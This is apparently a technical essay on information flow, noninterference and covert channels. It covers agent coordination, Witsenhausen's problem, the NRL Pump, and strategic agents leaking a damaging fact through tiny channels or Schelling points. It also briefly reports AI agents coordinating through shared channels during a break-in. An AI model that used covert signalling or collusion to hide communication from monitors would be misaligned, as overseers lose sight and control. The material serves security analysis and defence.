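Cuff and colleagues extend the problem to three agents, A, B and C, who must each take a different one of three tasks. Someone outside the group assigns A's task. A can talk only to B, and B can talk only to C.

The link from A to B must carry log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits per round. B's and C's tasks together reveal A's, since it is the one left over, and all of that information about A's task has to pass through this link. The link from B to C needs only log₂ 3 − log₂ 2 = 0.585 bits per round, which is enough for C to avoid A's task. C doesn't need to know B's task, because B can avoid C's. A first chooses a timetable for C that never clashes with A's own tasks and sends the timetable's number to B, which passes it on to C. A then sends B one more bit per round to indicate which of the two tasks not assigned to C is B's.

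Bloch and Kliewer (2013), in *Strong Coordination over a Line Network*, compare this kind of scheme with a simple one in which each agent tells the next about all the actions so far. The simple scheme would need 2.585 bits on the second link here. They proved that the lower rates are also enough for strong coordination if the agents have plenty of common randomness. In their example, three agents patrol a border, and the agents' order affects how much they must communicate. If C's movements depend on A's only through B's, putting C between A and B can increase the traffic, because C then has to relay everything B needs to know about A.

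If A can send separate messages to B and C, total communication falls from 2.17 to 1.84 bits per round. B does task 1 by default and C does task 2. If A is assigned one of those tasks, it tells the agent who does that task by default to switch to task 3. B and C each have to switch a third of the time, so each link carries 0.918 bits per round. Cuff and colleagues found a scheme that needs 0.891 bits per link, and no scheme can bring the total below 1.585.

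In the line from A to B to C, A never sends a message directly to C, but C's task depends on A's. A noninterference policy that permits this job must therefore list A ⇝ C as well as A ⇝ B and B ⇝ C.

### The price of a missing bit

The CHSH game from physics shows how a missing channel limits agents that have shared plans, and agents that have something stronger. It is named after John Clauser, Michael Horne, Abner Shimony and Richard Holt. A referee gives A a random bit s and B a random bit t. Without seeing each other's bits, A answers with a bit a and B answers with a bit b. They win if their answers match, except when s and t are both 1, in which case they win if their answers differ.

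A plan consists of four bits: A's answers a₀ and a₁ to the questions 0 and 1, and B's answers b₀ and b₁. To win every time, A and B would need a₀ = b₀, a₀ = b₁, a₁ = b₀ and a₁ ≠ b₁. The first three conditions make all four bits equal, which contradicts the last. Every plan loses on at least one of the four pairs of questions, so the best success rate is 75%, which A and B can achieve by always answering 0. Common randomness doesn't help, because it only lets them choose a plan at random.

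If A can send B one bit, they can win every time. A sends s and answers 0, and B answers 1 only when s and t are both 1. Without that bit, their best win rate is 75%.

Quantum entanglement makes up some of the difference. If A and B each hold one of a pair of entangled particles, and choose how to measure it according to the question, they can win about 85% of the time. Boris Tsirelson proved that no quantum strategy does better. A still can't use the particles to send B a message, since B is equally likely to get 0 or 1 whichever measurement A makes. Physicists call this condition no-signalling:

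P(b | s, t) = P(b | s′, t) for all s, s′, t and b

The no-signalling condition is a probabilistic form of noninterference. Halpern and O'Neill restate a definition by Gray and Syverson which requires that, for any program the public agent runs, everything it might see has the same probability whichever program the secret agent runs. If A and B choose their own questions in the game, with A as the secret agent and B as the public one, then A's program picks s and B sees t and b, so the definition reduces to the no-signalling equation. Programs that pick s at random add no further condition, because their probabilities are averages of those for the two fixed choices of s. Physicists also require the same condition with A and B swapped.

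Probabilistic noninterference allows stronger correlations than quantum mechanics does. A trusted device could take in both questions, toss a fair coin to choose A's answer a, and then give B the answer b that wins. A and B would win every time, but B's answer on its own would still look like a fair coin toss whatever A's question was, so the device satisfies probabilistic noninterference in both directions. The 75% limit therefore applies when the agents have only a plan, and a trusted third party that sees both questions can remove it without letting either agent signal to the other.

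The device must not reveal a to A before A chooses s. When t is 1, B's answer b equals a if s is 0 and the opposite of a if s is 1, so if A knew a first, it could choose s to make b whatever it liked. Halpern and O'Neill discuss a system with this flaw, which Wittbold and Johnson described in 1990. The secret agent sees a random bit and then enters a bit, and the public agent sees whether the two differ. The system passes a test that covers only the secret agent's inputs, since either input is compatible with either output, but the secret agent can send any message by choosing its bit to suit the random one. Gray and Syverson's definition detects the flaw because it covers programs that react to what the secret agent has already seen.

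### Information flow and information sharing

When A and B divide tasks using a shared list, B knows exactly what A is supposed to be doing, even though A has not interfered with B. This counts as secure under some definitions but not others.

McLean distinguishes information flow from information sharing. He criticises nondeducibility, a property that Sutherland proposed in 1986 as a definition of the absence of flow. In a system with a secret agent and a public one, let H be any possible sequence of values on the secret side and L any possible sequence on the public side. Nondeducibility requires that

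if P(H) > 0 and P(L) > 0, then P(H | L) > 0

Under this condition, nothing the public agent sees can rule out anything on the secret side. The condition is symmetric, because if a public observation L rules out a secret event H, then H also rules out L. A violation therefore doesn't show which way information travelled, or whether both sides got it from somewhere else.

McLean's example closely resembles the task-assignment problem. A public user picks a number, and the system shows it to a secret user, who must pick a different one. The public user can now rule out one possibility for the secret user's number, so the system violates nondeducibility. But information flows only from the public user to the secret one, which the policy allows. If we delete everything the secret user did, the public user still sees the same thing, so the system satisfies noninterference.

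The shared list fails nondeducibility for the same reason, because B's task rules out nearly everything that A might be doing. It also fails Halpern and O'Neill's total secrecy, which generalises nondeducibility to agents whose states change over time. Even a shared clock violates total secrecy, since an agent who knows that it is noon can rule out every state the other agent is in only at midnight. Their synchronous secrecy allows a shared clock because it covers only the states that the other agent could be in at that moment, but the list still fails it. The list also fails the probabilistic versions. Under fairly mild assumptions, these require the two agents' states to be statistically independent, and the purpose of the list is to make them dependent.

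Halpern and O'Neill's framework can accommodate a plan in two ways. One is to protect only part of A's state, such as its results but not its assignment. The other is to specify which possibilities B is allowed to rule out, such as those that contradict the plan. With either adjustment, the rovers can pass the non-probabilistic test, because B knows where A was heading but can't rule out any way A's day might have gone. They might still fail a probabilistic test if the same dust storm slowed them both.

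McLean proposed a model that takes time into account, requiring that A's past add nothing to a prediction of what B will see next once we know B's own past. If B read the whole list at the start, the list passes this test. If B uncovers one line a day and A reads ahead, A's past does help to predict B's next task, so the list fails even though A has influenced nothing. McLean rules out such false alarms by counting a violation only when the dependency is causal as well as statistical.

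The right definition depends on what could go wrong. If an enemy captures one of the reconnaissance drones and reads its copy of the plan, the enemy learns where the others are going. Noninterference between the drones does not prevent this, but a secrecy requirement that forbids them to carry each other's routes would. If the danger is instead that a hijacked drone might mislead the others or pass them instructions, noninterference is the right requirement, and a plan that they all received before take-off does no harm.

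## Acting on a shared environment: signals without messages

B can't find out from a plan agreed in advance what A has learnt since, but B can sometimes find out from traces A leaves in their shared environment. An ant that has found food lays a scent trail on its way home, and other ants follow the trail and add to it. Biologists call coordination through such traces stigmergy. The zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé coined the word in 1959 to explain how termites build a nest with nobody directing them. The half-built nest prompts each termite's next action, so the termites need no memory of the work and no awareness of one another.

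Stigmergy violates noninterference. If we delete the first ant's actions, the second ant smells nothing, so the first interferes with the second. People and programs also leave traces, for example by editing a shared file. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) mentions that OpenAI's agents communicated through shared channels when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in 2026.

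Ants' scent trails serve only as signals, so one could remove a trail without changing the rest of the ants' work. A termite's pellet of mud is both a signal and a piece of the nest, so removing the signal means removing that piece of the nest too.

### Witsenhausen's problem

In 1968 the control theorist Hans Witsenhausen published a small problem in which one agent's action both changes the shared environment and signals to another agent. The two agents try to bring a number, called the state, as close to zero as they can.

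1. The state starts at a random value x₀, which has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.
2. A sees x₀ exactly and adds any amount u₁ to it, so the state becomes x₁ = x₀ + u₁. This costs k²u₁².
3. B sees y = x₁ + v, where v is normal noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. B subtracts any amount u₂ for free, which leaves x₂ = x₁ − u₂. The remaining error costs x₂².

The agents agree on their rules beforehand, and want the lowest average total cost:

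J = E[k²u₁² + x₂²]

A therefore observes perfectly but is penalized for moving, while B observes poorly but moves without penalty. B does best to subtract its best estimate of x₁, whatever rule A uses. Researchers usually study the case k = 0.2 and σ = 5, where A's penalty is 0.04 times the square of the distance it moves.

### The best linear rule

If a single agent that forgets nothing faces a problem of this type, with normally distributed noise and quadratic costs, its best rule is linear, meaning that it multiplies its observations by fixed numbers. Before 1968, it was natural to expect that linear rules would also be best for teams.

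If A cancels the state completely, the cost is 0.04 × 25 = 1. If A does nothing, B's best estimate is 25/26 of its reading, and the average squared error is also 25/26, or 0.9615. Between these extremes, A can multiply the state by some number t, and the cost is

J(t) = (1 − t)² + 25t²/(25t² + 1)

The first term is A's effort and the second is B's error. *A Multistage Extension of Witsenhausen's Counterexample with Linear Signaling* (Zhu and Başar, 2026) shows that two values of t are equally good, ½(1 ± √(1 − 4k²)), or 0.958 and 0.042. At 0.958 A does almost nothing, and at 0.042 it cancels almost all of the state. Both give a total of 1 − k² = 0.96, only 0.16% less than if A stays idle. Shrinking the state reduces B's error, but the effort term rises by nearly as much.

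Adding a third agent between A and B improves the result slightly, if its actions are penalized at the same rate as A's and it observes the state with as much noise as B. In the best linear rule that Zhu and Başar found for this case, A removes about half the state, the middle agent subtracts three quarters of its reading, and the last agent deals with the rest. The total penalty is about 0.90.

### Moving the state to values B can recognise

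Witsenhausen's own rule does far better. A moves the state to 5 if it is positive and to −5 if it is negative.

Suppose x₀ is 7.3. A subtracts 2.3 to bring the state to 5, which costs 0.04 × 2.3² = 0.21. If the noise is −1.4, B reads 3.6. B knows the state can only be 5 or −5, and 3.6 is much closer to 5, so B subtracts 5 and the error is zero. If A had done nothing, B would have read 5.9, subtracted 5.7 and left an error of 1.6.

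B goes wrong only if the noise exceeds 5 in the wrong direction, which happens about once in 3.5 million runs. Nearly all the cost is therefore A's effort. On average this is

k²(σ² − 2hσ√(2/π) + h²)

where h is the distance of the two levels from zero. For h = 5 it comes to 0.4042. Mehmetoglu, Akyol and Rose (2014), in *A Deterministic Annealing Approach to Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, give the total as 0.404253, so B's mistakes add only about 0.00002.

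Levels of 4 and −4 require less control effort, because 4 is almost exactly the average distance of x₀ from zero. At these levels, B misreads the sign about once in 32,000 runs.

| A's rule | A's effort | B's error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel the state | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0.9615 | 0.9615 |
| Multiply the state by 0.958 | 0.0017 | 0.9583 | 0.96 |
| Multiply the state by 0.042 | 0.9183 | 0.0417 | 0.96 |
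| Move it to 5 or −5 | 0.4042 | 0.00002 | 0.4043 |
| Move it to 4 or −4 | 0.3634 | 0.0020 | 0.3654 |

The last row assumes that B uses only the sign of its reading. Zhu and Başar put the cost of a two-level rule at about 0.3648 with the ideal estimate and the ideal spacing.

If x₀ is 1, A spends effort pushing the state out to 4, although the team wants it at zero. An auditor who watched only A might take this for a fault or sabotage, and would find no message, because A signals through the position of the state.

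With more levels, A has less far to move. *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure* (Telsang, Djouadi and Charalambous, 2025) lists the seven levels of a rule by Lee, Lau and Ho: 0, ±6.5, ±13.2 and ±19.9. If A always moves to the nearest level, its effort costs about 0.14 on average, less than half as much as with two levels. The levels are still more than six units apart, so B seldom confuses them. Closer levels would reduce A's effort further, but B would make more mistakes.

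Mehmetoglu and colleagues list a cost of 0.190 for a rule with four levels and 0.1673 for a seven-level rule from 2001. The seven-level rule also tilts each level slightly, so that A doesn't have to move the state as far. Their own rule has ten tilted levels and costs 0.16692. Tseng (2019) reached 0.166897 in *A Generic Solver for Unconstrained Control Problems with Integral Functional Objectives*. Nearly two decades of searching thus lowered the cost by only about 0.0004. Handling two independent states at once, as with the blocks of tasks in the previous section, lowers the cost more. Tseng cites a rule for this version that costs 0.1527 per state.

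None of these rules is exactly optimal. Lu and Li (2026), in *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, proved that under any optimal rule, the ratio of the new state to the old keeps oscillating however large the state is. A rule with finitely many straight pieces can't produce this oscillation, although its cost can still be very close to the minimum.

If A does nothing, B's reading carries ½ log₂ 26, or 2.35 bits, about the original state x₀. With two levels it carries at most one bit, and with seven at most about 1.75. The team does much better with the levels even though B learns less about x₀, because B only needs to know where the state is now.

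### When signalling stops paying

One thing that removes the incentive is a high enough price for moving the state. Lu and Li found exactly where this happens. If σ is at most ½, a linear rule is best at every price. For larger σ, a linear rule is best when k is at least

(2 − q)√(1 − q²), where q is the number between 0 and 1 that solves σ²q(2 − q)(1 + q)² = 1

For σ = 5, this threshold is about k = 1.98, so the weight k² would have to be almost a hundred times the usual 0.04 before A should stop using levels.

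The incentive also disappears if B already knows what A knows. Ho and Chu called a team's information partially nested if, whenever one agent's action affects what a later agent observes, the later agent also knows everything the earlier one knew. Lu and Li credit them with proving that linear rules are then optimal for teams with normal noise and squared costs. In Witsenhausen's problem, B would have to be told x₀ for the information to be partially nested. Zhu and Başar point out that the cost then falls to zero, because A can do nothing and B can subtract x₀.

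Noninterference satisfies Ho and Chu's condition without requiring B to know what A knows, because A's actions never affect what B observes. Witsenhausen's set-up violates noninterference whichever rule A follows, because A could always move the state and B would observe the difference. A designer who must prevent this interference has to change what B observes.

Blinding B completely leaves A to do everything, and the best total is then 0.9615, the same as if A were idle. It is much better to let B's sensor read the state before A moves it. Let A remove a fraction a of the state, while B subtracts a fraction b of its reading. The cost is

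a² + 25(1 − a − b)² + b²

which is lowest when a and b are both 25/51, or about 0.49. The total is also 0.49. A pays only a quarter of what it would cost to cancel the state alone, and B passes on only about half of the noise.

The ban on interference therefore raises the lowest achievable cost from about 0.167 to 0.49 if the designer can move the sensor, and to 0.96 if the only option is to cut off B's observations. A direct link that carries x₀ to B would reduce the cost to zero. Signalling through the state is worthwhile when A can affect what B sees but can't tell B what A knows, as happens when a team is banned from sending messages but can still change the shared state.

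### Noise that the sender can see

Noise does not always close a channel of this kind. A can overcome Witsenhausen's noise by moving the levels far enough apart. Stronger noise can close the channel, as in Millen's two-state machine, where a third agent's random flips hid A's own.

Random flips of the shared state can hide A's action from B, but only if A doesn't know about the flips when it acts. If A sees them first, it can flip the state or leave it alone so that B sees whichever value A wants. The channel from A to B then has a capacity of one bit per observation, even though the flips are still random and B still knows nothing about them.

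Wittbold and Johnson made the general point in *Information Flow in Nondeterministic Systems* (1990) that noise hides an agent's choice only if the choice is independent of the noise. An agent that sees the noise before acting can base its choice on it. Their example was the system from the previous section whose output shows whether the secret agent's bit differs from a random bit that the agent saw first.

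This result undermined nondeducibility as a safeguard, because the system passes that test even though the secret agent can send one bit every round. The property may still be adequate if the secret agent does not want to communicate, but it gives no protection against a program that is trying to leak information, which was Lampson's original concern.

Wittbold and Johnson proposed a stronger test that covers strategies as well as inputs. A strategy is a rule that determines an agent's next input from everything the agent has seen so far. The test requires that the public agent can never rule out a strategy. The example fails because a public agent that sees an output of 1 can rule out the strategy of always making the output 0.

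The result doesn't affect noninterference in its original form, which never relied on noise. But anyone who relies on other users' activity to mask A's actions in a shared environment also has to check whether A can measure that activity before acting.

### A guessing game with one shared signal

In the examples so far, somebody designed the agents' rules. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) tested whether language models would develop complementary roles by themselves when their only link was a shared signal.

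Ten copies of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 each choose a whole number from 0 to 50, and the ten numbers must add up to a hidden target. After each round, every agent gets the same feedback, "too high" or "too low". The agents don't see one another's guesses or know how many others there are.

The feedback is a channel from each agent to all the others, because changing one agent's guess can change the feedback. It carries at most one bit per round, and that bit mixes information about the target with information about the other nine agents. Noninterference would require withholding the feedback, as with the rovers' score, but then the agents would also learn nothing about the target.

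Agents who think alike usually fail. If they all guess the same number, the total is a multiple of ten, so they can reach 230 or 240 but not a target of 237. To reach 237, some have to guess 23 and others 24. This would be easy with a plan agreed in advance. All the agents see the same feedback, so they could follow the same search for the total, with each agent's share of every total fixed beforehand. They would need at most nine rounds, even if the target could be anything from 0 to 500. Riedl's agents had no such plan and had to find some way to differ from each other.

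In 7,150 preliminary runs with groups of 3 to 15, each extra member lowered the odds of success by about 8%. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1, which makes a model's answers more random, increased the odds by about 50%. That fits the idea that private randomness helps agents stop moving in step.

The main experiment had 200 groups for each of three prompts. The first prompt explained only the game, the second also gave each agent a persona, and the third added an instruction to consider what the others might guess.

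Riedl looked for synergy, which is information that several agents' guesses provide jointly but not separately. Wittbold and Johnson's system is an extreme case. Neither the random bit nor the secret agent's bit alone says anything about the output if both are fair coin tosses, but together they determine it. One of Riedl's measures is

S = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − the sum over agents k of I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁)

where Vₜ is the group's error in round t and Xₖ,ₜ is how far agent k's guess was from an equal share of the target. S is positive if the group's error predicts the next error better than the individual guesses do when their contributions are added up. A second measure looks for synergy in how pairs of agents predict their own next guesses.

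The evidence for synergy is mixed. On the pair measure, 32% of groups scored significantly higher than shuffled versions of their own data. On S, only about 3.5% did, fewer than the 5% expected by chance, although a test that pooled all the groups was highly significant. The results also depend on how many bins the analysis sorts the guesses into. With three bins instead of two, groups given the third prompt failed one test of the pair measure but were the only groups to pass a stricter one.

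The third prompt had a clearer effect on how well three agents' guesses together predicted the group's next error. Their predictive power was clearly positive with that prompt and indistinguishable from zero with the other two. The best pair of agents' guesses predicted the error about as well as all three. Riedl attributes this to each agent adjusting to the common feedback, since the agents could not form ties with particular partners. Agents also differed from one another more consistently when they had personas, and most consistently with the third prompt.

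The overall success rate did not differ significantly between the three prompts. Neither synergy nor redundancy (the information that agents' guesses have in common) predicted success by itself, but the combination did (p = 0.014). *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) takes this to mean that performance improves only when both are present. That conclusion is too strong for a regression on one game, especially since Riedl warns that both quantities develop alongside success and are hard to separate from it.

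Llama 3.1 70B, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3 succeeded about as often as GPT-4.1. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B mostly kept oscillating between too high and too low. Qwen3, which reasons at length before answering, sometimes got stuck in endless loops as it tried to reconcile its own search with feedback that depended on the other agents' searches.

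## Reliable delivery from a less secret to a more secret network

Secret networks need a lot of information that isn't secret, such as weather reports and lists of spare parts. In this section, Low is the sender on the ordinary network and High is the receiver on the secret network. The flow policy allows Low to send High anything (Low ⇝ High) but forbids any information about High from reaching Low (High ⇝ Low).

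Sending messages from Low to High is an easy case for noninterference as long as Low doesn't need to know whether they arrive. Kang and Moskowitz (1993), in *A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication*, describe the two usual methods. Either High reads Low's files without leaving a trace, or Low writes into High's memory and gets no reply. If High reads, Low has to guess when it can safely delete a message, and may delete one that High hasn't read yet. If Low writes, it can't tell whether a message was lost or High has crashed, so it keeps sending.

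Moskowitz and Kang (1994) give a payroll example in *Covert Channels*. A public program sends a secret program an order to calculate the week's pay, then resets everyone's hours to zero. Normally the public program would wait for the secret one to finish before the reset, but then the secret program could send it a signal by varying how long it took. In one design that avoids this, the public program gets an immediate blank reply, and the system keeps old versions of the hours for the secret program to read later. Storage is limited, so the system eventually deletes old versions whether or not the secret program has read them. If the order never arrives, the public program gets no sign of the failure and resets the hours anyway.

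### Why reliable delivery needs a return flow

An acknowledgement from High is useful to Low only if it would have come later, or not at all, had High not received the message. The acknowledgement is therefore a case of observed help, and High interferes with Low by sending it.

A trusted buffer between the two networks solves part of the problem. If the buffer stores each message safely and sends the acknowledgement itself, Low can delete its copy without learning anything about High. With unlimited storage, this system would satisfy noninterference, and High could collect every message whenever it was ready. A real buffer fills up if High falls behind for long enough. It must then either drop messages, which makes delivery unreliable, or make Low wait, which creates a channel that carries information about High's speed to Low.

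Acknowledgements from High to Low can leak very little information. *Covert Channel Elimination Protocols*, by Ogurtsov, Orman and colleagues, describes a device designed by David Goldschlag that acknowledges every message after the same fixed time. If High hasn't confirmed a message by then, the device stops all traffic until somebody resets it by hand. High can only choose whether and when to cause a stoppage, which conveys about 10 bits over 1,000 messages. The device is slow because the fixed time has to be long enough for High at its slowest.

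### Timing the acknowledgements

The most secure design is a one-way optical link with a buffer on High's side. It leaks nothing because light travels only from Low to High, but it loses messages whenever the buffer overflows or the link corrupts them.

At the other extreme, a gateway can pass High's acknowledgements straight to Low and block everything else, but High can still choose when to send them. *A Case Study of Two NRL Pump Prototypes* (Kang, Moskowitz and colleagues, 1996) gives an example in which High can make each acknowledgement arrive after either 1 or 2 milliseconds, so Low can read the shorter delay as 0 and the longer one as 1.

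To find the capacity, let N(k) be the number of different sequences of delays that take exactly k milliseconds. Every sequence ends in either a 1 ms delay or a 2 ms delay, so

N(k) = N(k − 1) + N(k − 2)

This gives the Fibonacci numbers 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on, reaching 89 at 10 ms. In the long run, N(k) grows by a constant factor each millisecond. That factor is 2^C, where C is the capacity in bits per millisecond. Replacing N(k) by 2^(Ck) and dividing both sides by it gives

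2^(−C) + 2^(−2C) = 1

If x stands for 2^(−C), then x + x² = 1, so x is about 0.618 and C is about 0.694 bits per millisecond, or nearly 700 bits per second. To reach this rate, High has to choose the short delay 61.8% of the time, because short delays let it send more symbols per second. Using both delays equally often would give one bit every 1.5 ms, or 0.667 bits per millisecond. Kang and Moskowitz showed that extra delays of 3 ms, 4 ms and so on raise the capacity towards a limit of one bit per millisecond.

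A store-and-forward buffer stores each message from Low and acknowledges it immediately. While the buffer has room, High can't affect the timing of the acknowledgments. But High can leave messages in the buffer until it is full. Low then has to wait for High to remove one before the buffer can accept another, so High again controls each delay.

Ogurtsov and colleagues built such a buffer and estimated that High could send about 33 bits per second through it. This is probably too high for their set-up, because they divided 0.1 bits per acknowledgement by an average delay of 3 ms, measured when High wasn't signalling. When High was signalling, with deliberately long delays, the average was 25 ms or more, which would give at most about 4 bits per second.

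The Pump, which Kang and Moskowitz designed at the US Naval Research Laboratory, also stores messages in a buffer but delays its acknowledgements to Low. It chooses each delay at random, with a mean close to the average time High took to accept recent messages. Low therefore slows to High's pace, usually before the buffer fills. Delays longer than High's average would make both sides wait unnecessarily, and shorter ones would eventually let the buffer fill.

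The random delays follow an exponential distribution, which makes short delays the most likely but sets no upper limit. Kang and Moskowitz rejected distributions with an upper limit because High could then cause a longer delay, which Low would immediately recognise as a signal.

| Design | Can Low safely delete its copy? | Speed in one test | What High can send to Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-way link | No | Not in the test; the designer fixes the rate | Nothing |
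| Direct acknowledgement | Yes | 12 KB/s | 694 bits per second, with delays of 1 or 2 ms |
| Store-and-forward buffer | Yes | 9.7 KB/s | As much as with direct acknowledgement, once the buffer is full |
| Pump | Yes | 8.8 KB/s | Less, but the exact amount is hard to establish |

Ogurtsov and colleagues measured these speeds in tests where High was signalling by delaying some acknowledgements. The results don't contradict Kang and Moskowitz, who said that the Pump hardly reduces speed when nobody is signalling.

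None of the designs in the table can support jobs in which Low needs an answer. Kang and colleagues note that a program can use the Pump only if bare acknowledgements are enough. A database that must tell Low whether an update went through or aborted needs another kind of return flow.

### How much the Pump leaks

Kang and Moskowitz put the Pump's worst-case covert channel capacity at 1/n of an ordinary buffer's, where n is the number of messages the Pump can hold. If handling a message takes at least 1 ms, an ordinary buffer leaks at most 1,000 bits per second, and a Pump with room for 100 messages leaks at most 10 bits per second.

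They based this on three ways High might try to signal. In one, High answers quickly for a while to bring the average down, stops answering until the buffer is full, and then sends a symbol by choosing a delay. High repeats the whole cycle for each symbol. Ogurtsov and colleagues objected that other strategies, or combinations of these three, might do better. The average is a many-bit number that passes from High's side of the Pump to Low's with every message. When they set the Pump to average over only 30 messages and let High use about 100 messages to send each bit, the signal was plainly visible in a graph of the delays.

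Their own design, the Quantized Pump, has a bound that is easier to prove. High's side sends Low's side one bit every T seconds, as a signal to speed up or slow down by a fixed step. High therefore can't send more than 1/T bits per second, as long as the two sides don't affect each other in another way, such as competing for a processor. The design needs more storage, because Low may take many steps to slow down. If Low starts at 100 KB per second, each step is 10 KB per second and T is 10 seconds, the buffer needs room for up to 5.5 MB. In tests with T set to one second, the Quantized Pump was nearly as fast as the store-and-forward buffer.

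*Directed information and the NRL network pump* (2010), by Gorantla, Kadloor and colleagues including Moskowitz and Kang, treats the Pump as a communication system with feedback. *Characterizing the Efficacy of the NRL Network Pump in Mitigating Covert Timing Channels* (2011) uses the same approach to derive an upper bound on capacity, and also gives a scheme that High could use in practice. The scheme can send information at a positive rate indefinitely if the random delays have an upper limit. If they have no limit, its rate is zero, but it can still send a finite number of bits.

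A real Pump probably falls under the less secure case because, as Kang and Moskowitz admitted, it would have to cut off the longest delays so that Low isn't left waiting forever. A very late cut-off may keep the rate tiny, but the result for unlimited delays no longer applies.

### Building and certifying it

One early prototype counted a message as delivered once High's networking software had confirmed it, and then deleted its own copy. Kang and colleagues found that this could lose messages, because the application on High's side might not have stored them yet. Their other prototype waited for confirmation from the application but was slower, partly because it wrote every message to disk first.

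Certification was a further obstacle. In *Metric Methodology for the Creation of Environments and Processes*, Holmgren and Rich (2003) drafted a Protection Profile for the Pump, a formal statement of the threats it faces and the security requirements it must meet. They called the profile the key requirement for getting the Pump approved for US military use.

In 2005, Kang, Moskowitz and Chincheck published a history of the project that covers difficulties in manufacture and certification. According to their slides, the laboratory finished the hardware in January 2004, over ten years after the first paper. The Navy had accredited it, and about 60 units were in use, each costing defence customers $3,000. The slides list three lessons, which are the need for perseverance, patient customers, and funding to turn a research project into a certified product.

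### Short messages

Capacity is a long-run rate, so even a channel with zero capacity can carry a short message. In Moskowitz and Kang's example, a noiseless channel carries one bit per use, but each use takes twice as long as the one before (1 tick, then 2, then 4). After n uses, it has carried n bits in 2ⁿ − 1 ticks. The rate, n/(2ⁿ − 1), falls towards zero, but the first 4 bits take only 15 ticks. If a tick is a millisecond, 10 bits take about a second and 40 bits take about 35 years.

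Another of their examples is a channel that carries 100 bits in the first tick and only noise afterwards. Its capacity is also zero, as is the capacity of Goldschlag's device if nobody ever resets it.

Moskowitz and Kang therefore proposed a small message criterion to use alongside capacity. The designer specifies the tolerable leak by a message's length in bits, its transmission time, and its fidelity, or accuracy on arrival. A ten-bit message may be dangerous if it arrives within a second but harmless if it takes a week, and a sufficiently garbled one may be harmless at any speed. They set no general thresholds, because the tolerable leak depends on how sensitive the information is.

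They thought the Pump did well by this criterion because its design makes it very hard for High to send even a short message quickly. Capacity still matters for long files, which High could leak a little at a time.

### When one bit is enough

A Quantized Pump with T set to ten seconds leaks at most 8,640 bits a day. At that rate, a one-gigabyte archive would take about 2,500 years to leak, but the answer to a yes-or-no question would take ten seconds.

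As Schroeder de Witt argues, strategic agents can use that one answer to convey the most damaging fact. They don't need any bits to agree on what the message is about if that fact is a Schelling point, an option that people choose without communicating because each expects the others to choose it.

A limit on the number of bits therefore limits the harm only if at least one of these conditions holds:

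1. The sender is not strategic.
2. The agents don't share enough expectations to single out the same damaging fact.
3. The remaining capacity is below the entropy of the most damaging fact available to them.

Schroeder de Witt thinks that ordinary programs generally meet the condition about the sender, because they have no reason to leak a credit score rather than any other part of a record. This seems too generous, since the owner in Lampson's problem could have the service program written to leak exactly the credit score. Learnt agents, unlike such a program, may settle on a damaging fact that nobody picked in advance.

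The agents' need for shared expectations limits what they can signal. If eight facts look equally damaging, the sender needs three extra bits to identify the one it means. The agents must also agree on whether, for example, an odd number on the bill means yes or no, or the bit is useless. Schroeder de Witt cites studies in which language models converged on the same conventions without communicating, and preliminary work suggesting that this depends on common knowledge, shared material and repeated contact. Designers have well-developed tools for controlling which files an agent can read, but it is much less clear how they could control what agents expect of each other.

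The entropy condition is hard to meet when the damaging fact is rare. If one customer in a thousand has a certain diagnosis, the entropy is about 0.011 bits per customer, so a sender could identify the affected customers in a long list with about 11 bits per thousand names.

A capacity just below the entropy also isn't enough. Millen's two-state machine has a capacity of 0.53 bits when the other agents' flips cancel out nine times in ten. That is less than the one bit of entropy in a yes-or-no fact with equally likely answers, but a receiver who assumes the output is correct will be right 90% of the time. Schroeder de Witt's stricter version, which requires the channel to carry almost no information about the damaging fact, is safer to use.

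A limit on bits works much better when the harm depends on learning a whole secret. Suppose High holds a random 128-bit encryption key. Leaking 20 bits raises the chance of guessing the key at the first attempt from 2^(−128) to 2^(−108), and a strategic sender can't improve on this. In general, a receiver without a channel could pick one of the 2^m possible m-bit messages at random and act as if it had arrived. It would pick the right one with probability 2^(−m), so the channel can multiply the expected harm by at most 2^m.

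This proof assumes that the receiver is willing to act on a wrong guess, which is reasonable for someone trying out keys. But a lender would go out of business if it refused every applicant, so if it knows nothing about them, it may lend to them all. With one leaked bit per applicant, it can refuse only those who are likely to default. The harm to them rises from nothing to a refused loan, which is far more than double. A single bit is most dangerous when the receiver can use it to learn that an otherwise unprofitable action will be profitable.

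Researchers in quantitative information flow already measure leaks by their value to an adversary. Schroeder de Witt acknowledges this, but points out that their models specify in advance what the adversary values, whereas strategic agents can choose the most damaging fact to leak. He recommends designing systems so that agents can't do unacceptable harm with whatever communication remains possible. For the lender, that could mean restricting the grounds for refusing a loan, a safeguard that doesn't depend on measuring how many bits leak.

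## All-or-nothing transactions between parties that distrust each other

A sender on the ordinary network is finished once it knows it can delete its copy of a message. Other joint jobs require either both parties to act or neither. Lecture slides from the University of Washington give the example of a calendar program that reserves the same hour for two people. The program keeps the reservations if both succeed and cancels both if either fails. *Atomix* (2026) describes an AI agent that books a holiday. The agent can cancel the flight for a refund and the hotel for a fee, but it can't recall the confirmation email, so it should send the email only once the bookings are certain.

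Database engineers call such a group of steps a transaction. A transaction commits when its changes take effect and aborts when the system discards them. It is atomic if it takes effect completely or not at all. Overlapping transactions are serializable if they produce the same result as running them one after another in some order.

*Failure is (literally) an Option* (Engel et al., 2021) describes two-phase commit, the classical way to make a transaction atomic when the data sit on several computers. Each computer first makes its changes tentatively. A coordinator then asks all of them whether they are ready. If all vote yes, the coordinator tells them to commit; otherwise, it tells them to abort.

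A computer that votes yes and then receives an abort knows that another computer voted no. No protocol can avoid this, because if A is free to refuse and B must then refuse too, A interferes with B. The flow policy must therefore allow each participant's vote to reach the others. A vote can also carry information about people who have no part in the transaction, which is a harder problem.

### What an abort reveals

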